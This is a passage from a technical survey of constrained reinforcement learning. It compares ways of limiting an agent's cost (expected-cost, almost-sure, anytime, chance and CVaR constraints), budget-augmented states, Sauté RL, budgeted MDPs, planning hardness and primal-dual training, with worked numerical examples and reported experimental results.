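The order of the middle rows depends on the shares chosen. When CVaR averages over the worst share $\varepsilon$ of runs, the same calculation gives $p=\varepsilon/2$ and a success rate of $0.4+0.2\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=1$, CVaR is the plain average and the success rate is 0.6. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the result approaches that of the almost-sure limit. For the same share, CVaR is stricter than a chance constraint. If the worst 10% of runs must cost 2 on average, the agent can make the thorough attempt in only 5% of runs.

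CVaR also accounts for how far a run exceeds the budget, which a chance constraint ignores. Suppose the thorough attempt costs 300 instead of 3. The 10% chance constraint still allows it in a tenth of runs, although the average cost is then 30.9. The expected-cost limit allows it in one run in 299, and CVaR of the worst half in one run in 598. Sarykalin and colleagues see advantages in both approaches. Ignoring the size of extreme losses allows rare, enormous ones, but it also makes the estimate more stable when data on extreme losses are poor. CVaR describes the worst cases better only if the model of them is good.

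Under an almost-sure limit, a tiny change in the budget can have a large effect. With a budget of 2.99, the agent must always make the basic attempt, which succeeds 40% of the time. Raising the budget to 3 means it can always make the thorough attempt, which succeeds 80% of the time. Under the expected-cost limit, the same increase raises the success rate from 79.8% to 80%.

### When the resource can be replenished

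If no step can lower the running total, a run that ends within the budget was within it at every earlier step. Almost-sure and anytime limits are then equivalent. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) use this fact in *Sauté RL* to turn a limit on the total into a condition that the agent can check at every step. The equivalence holds for token budgets because tokens already used cannot be recovered.

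A limit on the final total differs from a limit on the running total when the agent can replenish the resource. In McMahan and Zhu's example, a car's cost is the fuel it burns, its budget is the capacity of its tank, and refuelling has a negative cost. Suppose a robot sets off with a full battery of 5 units and can gain 3 at a charging dock. On one route it uses 4 units to reach the dock and 4 afterwards, so its running total goes from 4 to 1 to 5. On another it needs 6 units to reach the dock and 2 afterwards, so the running total goes from 6 to 3 to 5. Both routes end at 5 and satisfy an almost-sure limit of 5, but on the second the battery dies before the robot reaches the dock.

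McMahan and Zhu point out that "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". Under an expected-cost limit, a plan can use more fuel than the car has in some runs if it uses less in others. An almost-sure limit applies to every run, but only to the run's total, so a plan can still run short early and make up the difference by refueling later. Only an anytime limit requires the car to have enough fuel at every point in every run.

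Even an anytime limit can model a battery incorrectly, because a battery cannot charge beyond full. If the robot docks after using only 1 unit, its running total becomes $1-3=-2$, as though a 5-unit battery held 7. McMahan and Zhu extend their method to running totals with both lower and upper bounds. A lower bound of zero rules out this excess charge, but it also prevents the robot from docking before it has used 3 units. A more accurate model would include the charge level in the state and let the dock add only as much as fits.

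### Learning under a limit on the worst runs

An example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows why expected cost is easier to work with than the other measures. An agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which earns 1 unit of reward and does 1 unit of damage, and going right, after which it earns no reward and does no damage. Under an almost-sure limit of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. Under an expected-cost limit of 5, a policy that goes left with probability 5/6 each time, regardless of past damage, is also optimal. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 of damage, but the random policy does no damage in one run in six, more than 5 units in about a third of runs, and more than 10 in about one run in seven.

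An expected-cost limit treats the two policies as equally good because expected cost depends only on how often a policy takes each action, which is also why linear programming works. These frequencies do not determine the chance of exceeding the budget, which depends on how costs combine within a run. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, add that the set of policies that satisfy a chance constraint is generally not convex, so a policy between two acceptable ones may be unacceptable. According to *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026), an agent also cannot optimise CVaR one step at a time, because the CVaR of a whole run does not break down into a CVaR for each step. The usual remedy is to keep track of the cost so far, which the next section covers.

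Computing CVaR directly takes two stages, since one must find where the worst share begins before averaging over it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to do both at once for investment portfolios. The formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}(C)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ is an auxiliary threshold. For a fixed $\eta$, the expression is an ordinary average of how far each run exceeds the threshold. In the example with $p=0.25$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, setting $\eta=1$ gives $1+2\times0.25\times2=2$, while $\eta=2$ gives 2.5 and $\eta=3$ gives 3. The lowest value is 2, which agrees with the earlier calculation, and the threshold that produces it is the value at risk.

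A learner can therefore adjust $\eta$ along with the policy. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, developed such algorithms for both CVaR and chance constraints, using a multiplier to enforce the limit. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) describes a two-stage update for a limit on the worst share of steps rather than of runs. The agent first collects some runs and updates the policy while keeping $\eta$ and the multiplier fixed. It then uses new runs from the updated policy to adjust $\eta$ and the multiplier.

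For a chance constraint, the learner can assign a run a cost of 1 if its total exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the probability of exceeding the budget, so the chance constraint becomes a limit of $\delta$ on expected cost.

Both methods learn from very few runs. The formula for CVaR ignores any run below the threshold, and the charge for a chance constraint is zero for every run within the budget. *Return Capping* (2025) criticises standard methods of maximising the CVaR of reward for discarding most of their data, and proposes an alternative that uses all of it. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) measures the problem by *relative variance*, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. With $N$ runs, it scales as $1/(pN)$ for a chance constraint, where $p$ is now the probability of exceeding the budget,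 and as $1/(\varepsilon N)$ for CVaR. If 2% of runs exceed the budget, a batch of 100 contains two such runs on average, and the estimate of that 2% is typically off by about 70% of its value. If only one run in 10,000 exceeds the budget, about nine in ten batches of 1,000 runs contain no such run and give the learner no information about how to avoid one.

Tangri and Calliess propose an estimate that every run contributes to. *Cantelli's inequality* bounds the chance of a high total using only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost. The chance of exceeding $B$ is at most $\varepsilon$ if

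$$\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1\Big)\sigma^2\le (B-\mu)^2\quad\text{and}\quad \mu\le B .$$

This inequality holds for any distribution of costs, so it is very conservative. For $\varepsilon=0.02$, it requires the mean cost to be at least seven standard deviations below the budget. In the example with two attempts and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it allows the thorough attempt in only 2.6% of runs, compared with 5% for CVaR and 10% for the chance constraint itself.

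Their main experiment includes a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and drains its battery with every motor command. At most 2% of runs may use more than 150 units. They trained each method 30 times from different random seeds and averaged the results over the second half of training.

| How the method limits cost | Runs over budget | Trainings that met the 2% limit | Reward |
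|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| Charge of 1 for each run over budget | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| CVaR, small policy updates | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| CVaR, with a multiplier | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| Cantelli's inequality | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |

Only the Cantelli method reliably kept to the limit, but it used just a tenth of the overspending allowed and earned 40% of the reward of the per-run charge, which had slightly too many violations. On another task, where a robot must reach a target while avoiding hazards, the better CVaR method met the limit in 87% of trainings, the same as the Cantelli method, and earned more reward. On a small frozen-lake puzzle, that CVaR method met the limit in 53% of trainings, compared with 87% for the Cantelli method, but earned a reward of 0.93, compared with 0.67.

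Another shortcut is to assume that total cost follows a normal distribution, which gives CVaR a simple formula. *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) makes this assumption and reports 1.93 times the performance of earlier methods on robot navigation, with every limit satisfied. But it also measures CVaR under this assumption, which can be badly wrong. For the four-legged robot, Tangri and Calliess calculated that a normal distribution with the observed mean and spread would underestimate the chance of exceeding the budget by a factor of about two million.

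### Matching the limit to the use

Suppose a company runs an agent on 10,000 tasks a month with a total budget of 20,000 units. Under the half-and-half policy from the example, each run costs 2 units on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation of the monthly total is $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$ units, or 0.5% of the budget. The company completes about 6,000 tasks. If it capped each run at 2 units instead, it would complete about 4,000 and leave half the budget unspent. An expected-cost limit is right for this kind of pooled spending, and lowering it by 1% would make the total unlikely to exceed 20,000.

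The calculation fails if the runs share a cause of overspending, such as a price rise or a broken tool that every run keeps retrying. All the costs then rise together, and averaging over more runs does not help. The right limit also depends on who pays. A customer who agrees to pay at most 2 units for one run gains nothing if other runs are cheap, so the same agent would need an almost-sure limit.

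Planning is also much easier under an expected-cost limit. McMahan and Zhu prove that planning under an anytime limit is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, even with one state, two actions and costs known in advance. This is because such planning includes the *knapsack problem*, in which one chooses items to maximise their total value without exceeding a weight limit. At each step the agent takes an item or leaves it, with the item's value as the reward and its weight as the cost. Under an expected-cost limit the same task is easy, because the agent can take the items with the most value per unit of weight and, when the next one no longer fits, take it with the probability that uses up the budget in expectation. With two or more anytime limits, even finding a policy that satisfies them is NP-hard. A practical advantage of anytime limits is that the best policy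 never needs to randomise.

A planner can sometimes use an expected-cost limit to guarantee a chance constraint. When costs are non-negative, the chance of exceeding $B$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[C]/B$ by *Markov's inequality*, so keeping the expected cost below $\delta B$ keeps that chance below $\delta$. This limit is stricter than the chance constraint, and how much that matters depends on the problem. In the example with two attempts, a 10% chance constraint would require an average cost of at most 0.2, which is impossible because even the basic attempt costs 1. Lu and Yi compared the two constraints on a simulated power grid with a storage battery, where the chance of overloading the lines beyond a set amount had to stay below 15%. The best policy earned 4.464 under the chance constraint and 4.455 under the expected-cost limit. The difference was larger when the algorithms had to estimate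 the grid's behaviour from samples. With 1,500 samples for each state and action, the chance-constrained method found an acceptable policy in 59 of 60 trials, while the expected-cost method found none even with 10,000.

An anytime limit fits a single robot's battery, which can never supply more energy than it holds. If somebody can fetch a stranded robot, a chance constraint may be better, because it lets the robot attempt more jobs in exchange for an occasional rescue. A chance constraint ignores how far a run exceeds the limit, but this is harmless here because the robot stops when the battery is empty, however much further it had to go. The size of the excess matters more when the limit is on damage, because once a run has exceeded that limit, a chance constraint gives the agent no reason to avoid doing more.

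For rare accidents, a designer can limit the expected number. Wachi and colleagues note in their survey that the chance of entering an unsafe state at least once is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers humanoid and flying robots, uses this bound, with costs set so that a limit on expected cost guarantees a limit on probability. If the first accident ends the run, the probability and the expected number are equal. But if one run in 1,000 enters a danger zone and stays there for 50 steps, the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05, which is 50 times the probability. A limit on the expected number would then rule out many policies with an acceptable risk.

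CVaR is more suitable when accidents vary in severity, provided there are enough data to estimate the worst ones. None of these limits rules out a single dangerous step that fits within the budget, so keeping to one does not by itself show that an agent is safe. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the point about dangerous steps for expected-cost limits. Sootla and colleagues argue for almost-sure limits in cases such as landing an aircraft, where a 0.99 probability of success may not be enough. But if every policy leaves some tiny probability that a sudden gust causes a crash, no policy satisfies an almost-sure limit of zero crashes. The designer must then either leave such gusts out of the model or use a chance constraint, which sets the highest acceptable probability of a crash.

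## What changes when the remaining budget is part of the state?

Under an almost-sure limit, the best action depends on how much of the budget the agent has already used, which the ordinary state may not include. The usual remedy is to add to the state the *remaining budget*, which is the initial budget minus what the agent has used so far. The agent can then check the limit at every step, and ordinary planning methods work again.

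### Subtracting each cost

Write $b$ for the remaining budget. A run starts with $b=B$, and a step that costs $c$ reduces it to $b-c$. The pair $(s,b)$ is the *budget-augmented state*. If costs are never negative, the agent stays within the budget as long as it only takes actions it can still pay for. The best reward it can expect from step $t$ onward is

$$V_t(s,b)=\max_{a:\ c(s,a)\le b}\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}\big(s',\,b-c(s,a)\big)\Big],\qquad V_H(s,b)=0,$$

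with a value of $-\infty$ wherever the agent cannot pay for any action. This is the Bellman equation of an ordinary MDP, so a planner can solve it backwards from the last step. When the cost of an action is itself random, the agent may take the action only if its highest possible cost fits.

The value of $-\infty$ keeps the planner from choosing actions that lead to dead ends. Suppose a robot has 3 units of charge left and considers a detour that uses 2. It would have 1 unit left after the detour, so if the only way to continue from there needs 2 more, it would be stuck. The planner has already assigned that situation a value of $-\infty$ when it considers the detour, so it rules the detour out. An agent that can always stop without using any of its budget never faces such a dead end.

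Replanning midway is also consistent again. An agent that replans with its remaining budget will arrive at the plan it already had, because what happened in other runs doesn't affect what it may do now.

A policy that ignores the remaining budget can do much worse than one that tracks it. Suppose the first step of a task costs 1 or 3 with equal probability and the total budget is 4. In the second step, the agent makes either the basic attempt from the earlier example (cost 1, success rate 0.4) or the thorough one (cost 3, success rate 0.8). An agent that does not know what the first step cost must always make the basic attempt to be sure of staying within budget. If it knows, it can make the thorough attempt whenever the first step cost 1, which raises its overall success rate from 0.4 to 0.6. McMahan and Zhu prove that the loss from ignoring the running total can be arbitrarily large, even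 with one state, two actions and two steps.

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives a spatial example. Two routes to a goal cross inside a hazardous region, and a robot incurs a cost for every moment it spends there. Both routes stay within the limit, but a robot that switches from one to the other at the crossing exceeds it. At the crossing, the robot's position does not show which route it took. Sootla and colleagues argue that the remaining budget is often crucial under an expected-cost limit too. Adding it to the state can't raise the best achievable reward under such a limit, since memoryless policies are enough, but it may make a good policy easier to learn.

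### Retrying with what is left

The two-attempt example becomes more interesting if the agent can try again after a failure for as long as its budget lasts. Let $V(b)$ be the best chance of success with $b$ units left. A failed basic attempt leaves $b-1$ and a failed thorough one leaves $b-3$, so

$$V(b)=\max\big\{\,0.4+0.6\,V(b-1),\ \ 0.8+0.2\,V(b-3)\,\big\},\qquad V(0)=0,$$

where the second option needs $b\ge 3$.

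| Units left | Basic attempt first | Thorough attempt first | $V(b)$ | Gain from the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | not possible | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.640 | not possible | 0.640 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.160 |
| 4 | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.957 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.032 |

With 3 units left, one thorough attempt is slightly more likely to succeed than up to three basic ones. With 4, the order of attempts affects average spending but not the chance of success. An agent that starts with the basic attempt spends $1+0.6\times3=2.8$ units on average, while one that starts with the thorough attempt spends $3+0.2\times1=3.2$. Both orders have the same value in the equation because unspent budget earns no reward. Even at 3 units, the thorough attempt raises the chance of success by only 0.016 and uses 1.04 more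 units on average. A company that could use the savings elsewhere would probably prefer the basic attempts, and it could include this preference by subtracting a small penalty from the reward for each unit spent.

Each unit in the table is worth less than the one before, so the value is *concave* in the budget. Not every problem with a strict limit has a concave value. If the agent has only one attempt, the first unit adds 0.4, the second adds nothing and the third adds another 0.4.

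When several tasks share a budget, concavity lets a planner assign one unit at a time to the task that gains most from it. *Welfare Maximization Algorithm for Solving Budget-Constrained Multi-Component POMDPs* (Vora, Grussing and colleagues, 2023) uses this to divide a maintenance budget among the parts of a building. The condition of each part declines at random, and the planner learns it only by paying for an inspection or a repair. The planner always knows how much it has spent, so the method adds that amount to the state. The paper proves concavity for a simpler case, in which a part declines by a fixed amount each period and a repair restores it fully. The method also relies on concavity for parts that decline at random, but without a proof.

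### Sauté RL

Deep reinforcement learning deals with environments that have too many states for a table, so a neural network represents the policy. Sootla and colleagues designed Sauté RL for this setting. It wraps the environment, adding the remaining budget to what the agent observes and changing the reward once the budget runs out. The learning algorithm needs almost no changes.

Their version allows for discounted costs. It tracks a rescaled budget $z$, which starts at $B$ and follows

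$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

The update divides by $\gamma$ because later costs are discounted, so the same budget covers more of them. With $\gamma=0.9$, a budget of 10 and a cost of 1 per step, the first update gives $(10-1)/0.9=10$, so the budget never falls and the agent can incur that cost at every step forever. A battery, by contrast, drains with use. In their experiments, Sootla and colleagues set the discount factor for Sauté's costs to 1, which makes the update a plain subtraction.

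Stated in terms of reward, the change is

$$\tilde r_n(s,z,a)=\begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } z\ge 0,\\ -n & \text{if } z<0,\end{cases}$$

where $n$ is a large number. In the ideal version $n$ is infinite, so any policy that might exceed the budget has infinitely bad value. Sootla and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal in this ideal version and has a finite value, it is also optimal under the almost-sure limit. An algorithm cannot learn from infinite penalties, so they also prove two results for finite $n$. An ordinary Bellman equation holds, with a best policy that depends only on $s$ and $z$, and the best achievable value converges to that of the ideal version as $n$ grows. The proofs assume a bounded, closed set of actions and conditions of boundedness and continuity that many simulated tasks meet.

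With a finite $n$, though, the agent can still trade budget violations for reward. Suppose $n=200$ and an action has one chance in 1,000 of taking the agent over budget for a single remaining step. The expected penalty is about 0.2, so the agent should take the action if it gains more reward than that. A finite penalty therefore deters likely violations much better than rare ones, and only an infinite penalty guarantees with probability one that the agent stays within budget.

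The main experiment used a simulated pendulum that must swing upright while avoiding a range of unsafe angles, with a budget of 30. Sootla and colleagues applied the wrapper to three standard algorithms (PPO, TRPO and SAC) and tested each trained policy on 100 runs. All the runs with Sauté stayed within the budget. Some runs exceeded it when the same algorithms used a multiplier instead, as did some with CPO, which builds a limit on expected cost into each policy update. The comparison is a little uneven because CPO and the multiplier versions limit only the average cost. The 100 runs also don't establish that a policy stays within budget with probability one, since a policy that exceeded the budget 3% of the time would pass the same test about once in 20 tries.

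On a double pendulum, where doing the task well tends to cause safety costs, the expected-cost methods met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Sauté stayed within the limit from every starting position and performed best overall. It did less well on a harder navigation task, in which the robot's observations have dozens of dimensions. A few runs exceeded the budget. In a few others, the agent sacrificed the task to stay safe, which lowered Sauté's average reward below that of the expected-cost methods.

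Sootla and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. Without the penalty, the agent behaved as if there were no limit. With the penalty but without the remaining budget in the state, it left much of the budget unused on the double pendulum and did worse at the task, much like the agent above that had to assume its first step had used a lot of the budget. On the single pendulum, removing the budget from the state did little harm, because runs there start from nearly the same position and have similar budgets left at any given step. Raising the penalty $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but at values of 10,000 and more, some runs went over budget again, probably because such large numbers destabilise training when the ordinary signal lies between 0 and 1.

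The budget is only the starting value of one part of the state, so a user can change it without retraining the policy. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from a few runs that exceeded the budget. An agent trained with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 kept to the limit more reliably. Writing a budget into a language model's prompt applies the same idea, although a model never trained with such a number may be unable to use it.

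Sauté does not prevent the agent from exceeding the budget during training. In their later paper, Sootla and colleagues try to reduce this with Simmer, which starts training with a very small budget and gradually raises it towards the real one. If costs run well above the current budget, Simmer lowers the budget again. They had noticed that smaller budgets led to smaller bursts of cost, perhaps because the agent quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe.

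### Handing out an allowance

Subtracting each cost from the remaining budget enforces the limit on every run, which is too strict when only the average cost matters. The robot that finds its door closed in a quarter of runs needs 8 more units to take the detour. With a strict budget of 3, it has only 1 unit left at the door, so it must give up whenever the door is closed. It succeeds in 75% of runs, while an expected-cost limit of 3 would allow 87.5%.

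*Budgeted MDPs* keep a budget in the state but use it to limit expected cost. Boutilier and Lu (2016), in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, introduced them for online advertising, where a company has one budget for a large population of users and does not know in advance how much to spend on each. The usual constrained MDP requires a fixed budget per user. Boutilier and Lu compute the best value for every budget at once, through the recursion

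$$V_t(s,b)=\max_{a,\ b_{s'}\ge 0}\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s',b_{s'})\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b_{s'}\le b ,$$

written here without discounting. Along with an action, the planner chooses an allowance $b_{s'}$ for each state that might follow. Only the average of these allowances has to fit within what remains after the present cost.

After the robot walks to the door, it has an average of 1 unit left. An open door requires no further units, so the planner can allocate nothing to that case and 4 units to a closed door, since $0.25\times4=1$. At a closed door, the robot's allowance has therefore risen from 3 to 4, even though the walk used 2 units. The recursion automatically produces this adjusted limit, which Chong and colleagues needed for consistent replanning. The robot then tosses a coin to choose between a detour that uses 8 units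 and giving up, which uses none, for an average of 4.

Without the coin toss, an allowance of 4 at the closed door would be worth no more than an allowance of 0. Boutilier and Lu show that for deterministic policies the value rises in jumps at a finite number of useful budget levels, and that the number of levels can grow exponentially with the horizon. Randomising between neighbouring levels removes the jumps and makes the value concave in the budget. The planner can then allocate the budget greedily, giving each bit to whichever possible next state gains the most value per unit. The same greedy rule divides the advertiser's budget among users.

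*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to environments with unknown odds and too many states to list. Its policy takes an allowance as input and outputs an action and the allowance for the next step. Unlike Boutilier and Lu's recursion, it sets a single allowance before it knows which state will follow. This makes no difference in the door example. The policy can pass on 4 units whether or not the door is open, because a robot that finds it open will spend none of them, and the limit applies to expected spending rather than to the allowances.

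A neural network estimates the expected reward and cost of every combination of action and next allowance. For a given budget, the policy then chooses at random between two combinations, one with an expected cost below the budget and one with an expected cost above it, as the robot does with its coin toss. During training, Carrara and colleagues draw the starting budget at random so that the training data also include cautious behaviour. They tested the method on simulated spoken dialogue and motorway driving, where one trained policy can serve users who accept different levels of risk.

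In ordinary discounted problems, repeated Bellman updates converge because each one brings any two sets of value estimates closer together. But Carrara and colleagues prove that their budgeted update lacks this property and can push two sets of estimates apart by any factor. This happens when two actions have nearly the same expected cost but very different rewards, because a tiny change in the estimated costs can then completely change the choice of action. They conjecture that the updates converge if reward changes smoothly with cost, and they observed convergence in their experiments.

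### Ruling out actions by their least future cost

A more recent approach learns which actions fit the remaining budget before it considers reward. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) calls this *budget-conditioned reachability*. The agent learns from a fixed set of recorded runs, which suits ships and other systems where trial and error would be dangerous. It estimates $Q_C^*(s,a)$, the lowest expected cost any policy could achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. With a remaining budget of $\delta$, it may take only actions with $Q_C^*(s,a)\le\delta$. It chooses among these to maximise reward using a standard algorithm, so there is no multiplier to adjust.

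If nothing in the environment is random, the agent can update $\delta$ by Sauté's rule, subtracting the actual cost and dividing by $\gamma$. A deterministic policy then respects the budget if and only if it takes only allowed actions, so restricting the agent to those actions excludes no deterministic policy that respects the budget.

This equivalence fails when transitions are random. Suppose the robot must make the 8-unit detour whenever the door is closed and has a budget of 5. The lowest expected cost of walking to the door is $2+0.25\times8=4$, so the walk is allowed. But if the door turns out to be closed, the robot has 3 units left and needs 8, so no action is allowed. The paper therefore replaces subtraction with

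$$\delta'=V_C^*(s')+\frac{\delta-Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

where $V_C^*(s')$ is the lowest expected cost from the state that actually follows. Without discounting, the robot gets $8+5-4=9$ units at a closed door and $0+5-4=1$ at an open one. It can now always continue, but a run with a closed door costs at least 10, twice the original budget. The average allowance is $0.25\times9+0.75\times1=3$, exactly what is left after the walk. The rule is thus a fixed way of handing out expected allowances, and it guarantees only that expected cost stays within the limit.

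The rule also excludes some policies that meet the limit. It gives every next state the least it needs plus an equal share of what is left over, here 1 unit. That unit may be useless at the open door. Boutilier and Lu's planner could instead give the whole surplus to the closed door, which would then have 12 units. The rule restricts randomising too. In the example with a single attempt and a budget of 2, it never allows the thorough attempt, so it excludes the coin toss that is best under an expected-cost limit.

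The loss was small on the paper's grid world, where linear programming gave the true optimum. The method always met the limit, and the gap in reward disappeared as the agent's movements became more predictable. On 38 standard tasks with recorded data, the method's average cost stayed within the limit on every task, and it earned the highest reward of the methods compared on 16 of them. Individual results varied a lot around these averages. On one task the mean cost was 0.79 times the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some results must have been well over the limit.

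The paper also used about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait to train an agent to navigate through heavy traffic. In simulation, the agent came within 555 metres of another vessel in 26% of cases, compared with 30% for the recorded captains. It reached its destination 88% of the time. Three rival methods had fewer close encounters, at 11%, 17% and 23%, but reached the destination in 0%, 23% and 73% of runs, respectively.

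### The price in computation

Adding the remaining budget to the state multiplies the size of a planner's table by the number of budgets it must distinguish. For a strict limit, McMahan and Zhu reduce this number by working forwards from the start and listing only the running cost totals that the agent could reach without breaking the limit. They call the largest number of distinct totals at any step the *cost diversity*, and planning time is proportional to it. If every cost is a whole number of cents and the budget is \$100, there are at most 10,001 totals. But if costs have many decimal places, each new action can double the number. On random problems with two actions and only 15 steps, the exact method took about a minute.

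No method is likely to avoid this growth in every case, because planning under an anytime limit includes the knapsack problem. McMahan and Zhu prove that this planning problem is NP-complete with one state, two actions and whole-number costs and rewards. Randomising does not help as it can under an expected-cost limit, because every action that a randomised policy might take has to respect the anytime limit, so the agent can replace each random choice with the best of its possible actions and lose nothing.

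The best deterministic policy is hard to compute even when the limit applies only to expected cost. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (Feinberg, 2000) proves this by showing that the task includes the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a known hard problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Linear programming avoids this difficulty only because it allows randomized policies.

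These results concern exact solutions, but McMahan and Zhu get an approximate one by rounding each cost down to a multiple of a fixed unit, so that many different totals become equal. Suppose an agent has a budget of a million tokens and makes 50 calls. Rounding each call down to the nearest thousand tokens means the planner tracks about 1,000 levels instead of a million. The rounding hides fewer than 1,000 tokens per call, so any overspending is less than 50,000 tokens, or 5% of the budget. The agent's expected reward is at least as high as that of the best policy that keeps strictly to the budget. With a tolerance of 10%, their method solved problems with 100 steps in about two seconds.

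If any overspending is unacceptable, the planner can apply the same method to a slightly smaller budget. This keeps the agent within the original budget, but its reward may be much lower, because a small cut to a strict limit can rule out a valuable action. On McMahan and Zhu's random problems, the method earned nearly the same reward with either budget, even in the worst trials, so such losses may be uncommon when there are many small choices.

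*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) presents a method that keeps the budget exact and gives up a little reward instead. The planner tracks the reward it must still earn and minimises cost, rather than tracking the budget and maximising reward. In the retry example, suppose the agent must succeed with probability at least 0.88. If it starts with a thorough attempt, the chance of success after a failure, $v'$, must satisfy $0.8+0.2v'\ge0.88$, so $v'\ge0.4$. One more unit is enough for that, bringing the total to 4. The planner repeats this for different reward requirements and chooses the highest one whose minimum cost fits the budget.

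Because the table now lists rewards, the planner can round them without affecting whether the agent stays within its budget. McMahan proves that this gives a deterministic policy within any chosen distance of the best, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the precision required. The result covers a single limit, which can be expected, almost-sure or anytime. The bound on the running time still grows with the seventh power of the horizon and the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the horizon could multiply it by 128.

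This result is consistent with McMahan and Zhu's earlier theorem that even approximate solutions are NP-hard to find, because that theorem applies when there are at least two limits and McMahan's method handles one. The method can come within a fixed amount of the best reward if the largest reward is not too large relative to the size of the problem, and within a fixed percentage if no reward is negative. McMahan argues that these assumptions are unavoidable, since without them the problem would include others that are known to be hard to approximate. A problem can be NP-hard to solve exactly but easy to approximate, as the knapsack problem is.

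Chance constraints remain hard to approximate, even when there is only one. It is also hard to satisfy two strict limits together, such as limits on money and time, unless the agent can stop at any moment without using more of either. Such an agent can satisfy both limits by stopping immediately, but it still has to find a policy that achieves something before it stops.

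## How do deep reinforcement learning methods enforce a cost limit?

A neural network can represent a policy for far more states than a table can list, but linear programming can no longer solve for the policy exactly. Deep reinforcement learning adjusts the network's parameters in small steps, using recorded runs to estimate which changes would raise the reward. Sauté RL, described in the previous section, enforces a limit on every run by adding the remaining budget to the state. Most other methods limit expected cost, and they differ mainly in how each training step balances reward against cost.

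### Learning the price of a unit of cost

The most common approach is *primal-dual training*, which learns the policy and the multiplier together. In each round, the learner runs the current policy and records the rewards and costs. From these records it trains two *critics*, networks that estimate the future reward and the future cost. It then adjusts the policy to favour actions with a high estimated reward minus $\lambda$ times their estimated cost. Finally, it updates the multiplier:

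$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat C_k-B)\big).$$

Here $\hat C_k$ is the average cost of the runs in round $k$, and $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the budget and falls while it is below.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) keep separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic for the combined score would be out of date when the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ changes quickly. They also divide the combined objective by $1+\lambda$, since a large multiplier would otherwise make policy updates too large.

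The example with two attempts shows what can go wrong. The basic attempt costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.4, the thorough one costs 3 and succeeds with probability 0.8, and the average cost must not exceed 2. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0.05, the step size is 0.1, and the learner finds the best policy for the current multiplier in every round.

| Round | Multiplier | Score of basic attempt | Score of thorough attempt | Cost of chosen attempt |
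|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 |

From the second round on, the multiplier alternates between 0.15 and 0.25, and the policy switches with it. The averages are correct, as they were when the agent adjusted the multiplier while working. But a designer who stops training gets only one of the two policies, which either breaks the limit or leaves half the budget unused. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 0.2 but doesn't fix this, because the best policy at any multiplier other than 0.2 is still one of these two.

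### Damping the oscillation

In practice, a learner also oscillates because its policy takes time to respond to a change in the multiplier. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed this when training a robot to divide its time between regions. With primal-dual training, the multiplier passed the value at which the policy should switch after about 382,000 runs, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing during the delay, which made the later violation larger.

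The two-attempt example can reproduce this delay. Let the agent make the thorough attempt with probability $p$, and let training change $p$ gradually in the direction that raises the score. The score's slope in $p$ is $0.4-2\lambda$, and the average cost exceeds the budget by $2p-1$. With $x=p-0.5$ and $y=\lambda-0.2$, training follows

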